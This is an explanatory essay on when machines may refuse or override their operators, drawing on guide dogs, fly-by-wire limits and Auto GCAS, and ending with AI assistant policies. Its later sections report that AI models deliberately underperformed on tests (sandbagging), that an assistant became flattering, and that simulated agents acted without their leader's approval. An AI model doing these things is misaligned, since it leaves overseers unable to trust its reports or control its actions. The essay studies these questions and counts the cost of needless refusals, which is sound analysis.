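But comparing options takes time, and some failures develop within seconds. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to those failures, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought nobody should build the plant.

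## When a machine should refuse or override its operator

The automatic response that Bainbridge wanted for the fastest failures acts without the operator's agreement, and perhaps against their command. Like a guide dog, a machine can go against its operator either by refusing, which means openly withholding support, or by overriding, which means replacing the operator's command with its own action.

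### Intelligent disobedience

The Seeing Eye's *Stage 3* (2024), a booklet from a guide dog school in New Jersey, explains how dog and handler cross a street. The handler listens to the traffic and gives the command "forward". The dog walks straight from kerb to kerb and avoids cars that enter the crossing. Trainers also teach the dog to ignore a command that would endanger the pair, such as one to cross against traffic or step off a subway platform when there is no train. The school calls this intelligent disobedience. The dog's power to refuse is narrow, since the handler still chooses the destination and when to set off.

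Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, proposed building a robot that can do the same. They describe a handler who doesn't know that a car is coming and says "hop up", the usual command to a dog that has stalled. To refuse properly, the robot has to go through five steps:

1. It holds standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants now, for example to reach a certain shop.
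3. It infers how the handler plans to get there, which may mean telling apart two nearby crossings.
4. It checks whether the command conflicts with the standing goals.
5. If so, it mediates, by waiting, leading the handler to another crossing or ignoring the command.

A wheelchair that won't drive into a wall doesn't qualify, because it does this regardless of what its user is trying to do. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) applies the same steps to a robot in a care home for the elderly.

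If the handler's plan would only fail to serve the handler's own goal, Mirsky and Stone want the robot to ask or explain before it disobeys. They would judge it partly by how many conflicts it resolves without disobeying. This matters because most of a cautious robot's refusals would be needless. Suppose that 5 of a handler's 1,000 commands to cross are dangerous, and that the robot refuses all 5 and 2% of the rest. Then 20 of its 25 refusals are needless. Each refusal may still be justified under the break-even rule, since losing a few seconds is trivial compared with a collision. But a handler may start leaving the robot at home if four out of five of its refusals are mistakes.

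### A scale of disobedience

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) extends the idea to machines in general and gives an example of disobedience at each of six levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the machine may do | Mirsky's example of disobedience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Follow a fixed routine | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
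| 1 | Support a person's actions | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2 | Do well-defined subtasks alone | A robot vacuum won't go on cleaning when a small animal is in its path |
| 3 | Work alone in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a human's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Work alone within constraints | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted safety zone in an emergency |
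| 5 | Work alone in all conditions | A farm management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

The risks don't rise evenly along this scale. The vacuum's owner can use a broom instead, while the surgical robot stops a person in the middle of a task. The warehouse robot breaks a rule that other people may rely on to stay safe. The grammar checker is the least convincing example. Mirsky writes that at level 1 the user still decides whether to accept a correction, but this tool takes that decision away, even though a lawyer who dismissed the suggestion may have been quoting someone else's mistake.

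Mirsky limits the proposal, saying that research should begin with machines whose goals fully match those of their human teammates, that independent action should have clear boundaries, and that human designers should keep ultimate control. Mirsky also warns that people could get around a machine's safeguards by exploiting its capacity to disobey.

### Hard and soft flight limits

For decades, airliners have had computers that can override the pilot. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, so they can also limit those commands. The limits keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can safely fly.

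Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot can't exceed however far they move the stick. Boeing uses soft limits. According to Aviation Today (1999), warnings go off and the controls grow heavier near a threshold, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* quotes Boeing's principle that the pilot is "the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane".

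The dispute is sharpest over load, measured in multiples of gravity (g). An Airbus pilot trying to avoid a mountain can pull at most 2.5 g. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked for a US pilots' union, conceded that more than 3.8 g might damage the structure but observed that it "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". Supporters of the hard limit argue that it lets a frightened pilot pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how much load the wings can bear.

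Accident rates don't show whether limits should be hard, so that pilots cannot override them, or soft, so that they can. Airbus (2023) reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. But it counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among these aircraft, and their limits are soft, so the figure supports having limits but not making them hard. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in many other ways, which could explain part of the fall.

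According to Airbus, hard limits survive any single failure but may also be lost after several, as the stall protection was on Air France 447. A pilot who has learned to rely on a limit needs to know immediately when it is gone.

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has more authority than a flight limit because it flies the aircraft. Pilots of fast jets can black out in tight turns or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

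The system repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and many probably would if it kept interfering with their flying.

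#### How it decides when to act

To find out what pilots would count as interference, the developers of Auto GCAS had them dive towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Auto GCAS has to act within the "nuisance budget", the time between the point where an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it can still clear the ground.

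A rough calculation shows why a strong pull helps. If the aircraft's path during the pull-up is approximately part of a circle, the height it loses is

$$h \approx \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{g(n-1)}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\gamma$ the angle of the dive, $g$ the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²) and $n$ the pull in multiples of $g$. At 150 metres per second in a 30° dive, a 5 g pull needs about 77 metres and a 2 g pull about 307. The aircraft is losing 75 metres a second, so the gentler recovery has to start about 3 seconds sooner. If the pilot's nuisance budget were 1.5 seconds, every 2 g recovery would come too early.

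The late start also lets Auto GCAS tell when its pilot needs overriding. The system waits until almost any alert pilot would already have pulled up and treats the lack of a pull-up as the evidence, without measuring whether the pilot is conscious.

#### Saves and nuisances

*In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) describes a rescue by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). A student blacked out at 17,000 feet in a turning fight. Twenty-two seconds later the student's F-16 was almost 50° nose-down and going supersonic, and the instructor, in another aircraft, called "2 recover!" The instructor called again two seconds later. During the third call, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS pulled the F-16 up. The student could not respond to any of the calls and presumably could not have responded to a cockpit alarm either.

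By April 2022 the US Air Force credited its automatic ground collision avoidance system (AGCAS) with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in the 12 F-16s. These counts rest on judgements about what would otherwise have happened, and some of the pilots might have recovered unaided. In two cases in 2020, Popular Science reports, the pilots regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped to complete it. But the system had engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, which left them very little time to wake up.

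The developers aimed to prevent 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. One pilot in the Air Force's 422nd test squadron told Jaros that the squadron had had three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying, but also mentioned many early complaints about pull-ups during strafing runs. Pilots can cancel a pull-up with a paddle switch on the stick. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose main reason for trusting the system was its low rate of false alarms. The pilots also liked the two arrows on the display that move together as a pull-up approaches, and the manoeuvre itself, which is the one pilots learn in training.

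Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively and use the arrows to judge how low they can go. The system's design assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had it.

#### The same idea in light aircraft

Two research reports sponsored by the FAA studied automatic ground collision avoidance for small private aircraft, using NASA software. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, report few unnecessary activations in 53 test flights totaling 61 hours. But Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, ran the software on position data from more than 8,000 real flights and found that it would have pulled up unnecessarily in over 30% of them, especially near airports.

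That is very roughly 800 flights with an unneeded pull-up for every 1,000 hours, compared with three pull-ups in the fighter squadron. A short test programme may include too few of the low approaches, practice emergency landings and touch-and-go landings that are common in ordinary private flying. Some false activations came from the recorded altitudes rather than from the flying. Still, owners would probably not put up with even a tenth of that rate. The same software prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated cases, so a study that measured only protection would have made it look ready for use.

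### Who should have the last word

One argument for final human authority is that the operator may have information the machine lacks. Rogers's pilot can see the mountain, while the load limiter has no information about it. The machine's information can also be false, as it was for MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. For this reason LeClair and colleagues require a manual disconnect that lets the pilot take over immediately.

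Mirsky and Stone point out that once a robot can override its handler, its designers become accountable for what follows. If pilots were responsible for the flight but the machine could always override them, they would be blamed for decisions they couldn't change. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, thinks automatic ground avoidance deserves serious consideration for airliners, but notes that pilots insist on having final authority. Blind people have a similar interest in deciding which risks to take on their own walks.

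The strongest argument for letting a machine override its operator is that final authority doesn't help an operator who can't use it. Warnings had already failed to stop aircraft from crashing into the ground. Lyons and colleagues explain that warnings are prone to false alarms and need a conscious pilot, who may still misread the warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because "final authority" covers both who acts when the operator does nothing and whose command prevails when the operator and machine conflict. Auto GCAS acts when the pilot does nothing, but the pilot can override it. A hard limit overrides the pilot, but only at the edge of the flight envelope. An assessor can therefore accept automatic action in an emergency without accepting a machine that overrides the operator.

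A disoriented pilot who is certain that up is down may cancel an automatic pull-up that would have saved them, and the machine can't distinguish this pilot from one who has spotted a fault. Designers who keep the cancel switch accept some of these deaths in exchange for protection against false activations. This trade is reasonable while false activations still happen, but becomes harder to defend as they get rarer.

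### Experiments on refusal and on acting without approval

Mirsky recounts that in 2015 Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz set out a procedure for a robot to evaluate an order, after which it can explain why it refuses. The procedure takes account of competing goals, social obligations and the likely consequences of obeying. Mirsky wants machines to look beyond the immediate order to what may follow. For example, a guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely but recognise that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. If it proposes another route at once, it may never have to refuse at the kerb.

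Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, put 27 people, most of them without flying experience, in a simulated aircraft that an AI pilot flew. Their job was to survey ships, some of which had weapons, and they could click on a map to send the aircraft somewhere. The AI pilot behaved in four ways:

- It flew wherever the participant clicked.
- It treated the click as a request. If it could not comply, it displayed an alert and went on with its own search pattern.
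- It flew to the chosen point but steered around the ships' weapon ranges, and showed its planned path as a green trail.
- It offered an improved search pattern, which the participant could accept or reject.

Each participant tried all four versions of the AI pilot with both 10 slow ships and 20 faster ones. Agbeyibor and colleagues expected that an AI pilot that shared authority without explaining itself would raise workload and reduce situation awareness. They found that the AI pilot's behaviour and the difficulty of the task both significantly affected how well person and machine worked together. But the four versions differ in how much they help as well as in whether they obey, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of refusal. A cleaner test would have the AI pilot turn down the same requests with and without a reason.

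The third version is worth copying regardless of the results, because it rejects only the dangerous part of the command and still takes the person where they wanted to go.

Kroon (2025), in *Put Words into Action*, studied what happens after a machine acts without its operator's approval. Thirty people each led two software agents on a simulated search-and-rescue mission. About a third of the way through, the agents began acting without the leader's approval. One agent then promised to do better. For one of two groups of leaders, it also reduced its own autonomy and let the leader restrict its cooperation with the other agent.

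Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only about 15 people in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of giving up authority. Participants also reported that the agents' communication and shared understanding of the task fell short of their expectations, which may have mattered more to them than who held the controls. Still, designers shouldn't assume that a machine that oversteps can win back trust by giving up authority.

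### AI assistants that decline

AI assistants refuse far more often than aircraft do, and some of their refusals are hard to recognize. In 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and added tests for flattery to its quality checks. Mirsky classes the correction as level 2 disobedience, since the assistant now overrides the user's implied wish for agreement. That stretches the term, because few users have asked an assistant to agree with them when they are wrong.

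Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, lets the model refuse a task openly, as a conscientious objector. Claude need not always give its reasons, but it should tell people what it won't help with so that they can look elsewhere. It should not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. It should also raise doubts before starting a task where possible, because abandoning work halfway can do more harm than never starting.

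Claude may refuse to act, but it has much less freedom when people want to stop or correct it. It may object, but it should not resist by lying, sabotaging the work or evading monitoring. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. The drawback, which the cancel switch in a fighter shares, is that the model would give way even when it was right.

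OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, takes a similar position but relies more on written rules. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement, so Claude has more room to refuse something that no rule mentions. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's above those of developers and users, and some prohibitions hold whatever a user asks. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wants the model to be open about not complying, even if it doesn't give the reason, and forbids it from secretly doing worse work. It also bars the model from pursuing goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app mostly list harmful kinds of output to avoid, with less on how the model should refuse.

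### Hidden underperformance

Developers have reason to write rules against secret underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that models could hide abilities in tests when told to. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that models sometimes did so without instruction. In artificial test situations, a model sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose when it had reason to think a high score would count against it.

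A refusal leaves the user free to do the job another way, whereas a secretly weakened answer makes the user think the job is done. For example, someone whose assistant skims a contract and reports no problems will sign it, but if the assistant had declined to check it, they could have called a lawyer.

Hidden underperformance also makes the evidence people use to supervise a machine less reliable. Suppose a model could answer 90 of 100 test questions but deliberately answers only 60. An assessor applying the four-question test would mistake withheld support for limited ability. The developer might then release the model with safeguards designed for a weaker one. An assessor can look for this by giving the model the same questions with and without a reason to score badly, much as they might check whether an autopilot drops out mainly during radio calls. A gap between the scores is a warning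 sign, but a model that detected that both versions were tests could score the same on each.

### A checklist for an acceptable refusal

A refusal or override is easier to accept if it meets five conditions.

- **Announced.** The operator learns of it at once, through a channel they will notice while busy.
- **Explained.** The operator can find out why. The explanation may come later if there is no time. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which operators did better when they could ask for information than when the machine gave it in a fixed order.
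- **Reversible.** The operator can cancel it, or a named person with more authority can.
- **Logged.** A record shows what the operator commanded, what the machine did and what information it had.
- **Leaves the operator able to act.** The operator gets back a task they can still do, with enough time to do it.

The table applies the list to Auto GCAS and to the AI pilot that treats a click as a request.

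| Condition | Auto GCAS | AI pilot that declines a destination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | Yes. Arrows close on the display, and a 5 g pull is hard to miss | Yes, by an alert |
| Explained | In advance. The system has one purpose, which pilots learn in training | Weakly. An alert that it is unable to comply doesn't tell the operator what to change |
| Reversible | Yes, with the paddle switch | No. The operator can ask again but can't insist |
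| Logged | Yes. Investigators can reconstruct a save second by second | Yes. The simulator recorded alerts and clicks |
| Leaves the operator able to act | Yes, if conscious. The aircraft is upright and climbing | Partly. The operator can choose another point but can't fly the aircraft |

Auto GCAS works well mainly because it does one thing for a few seconds and then stops. The AI pilot's refusal could be acceptable if the requested point lay within range of a ship's weapons and the operator had no way to judge that. It would be much harder to justify if the program only rated its own search pattern more highly. Because the same alert could cover both cases, it should show the reason for the refusal and the nearest point the aircraft can safely reach. If the reason is only efficiency, the operator should be able to override the refusal with a second click.
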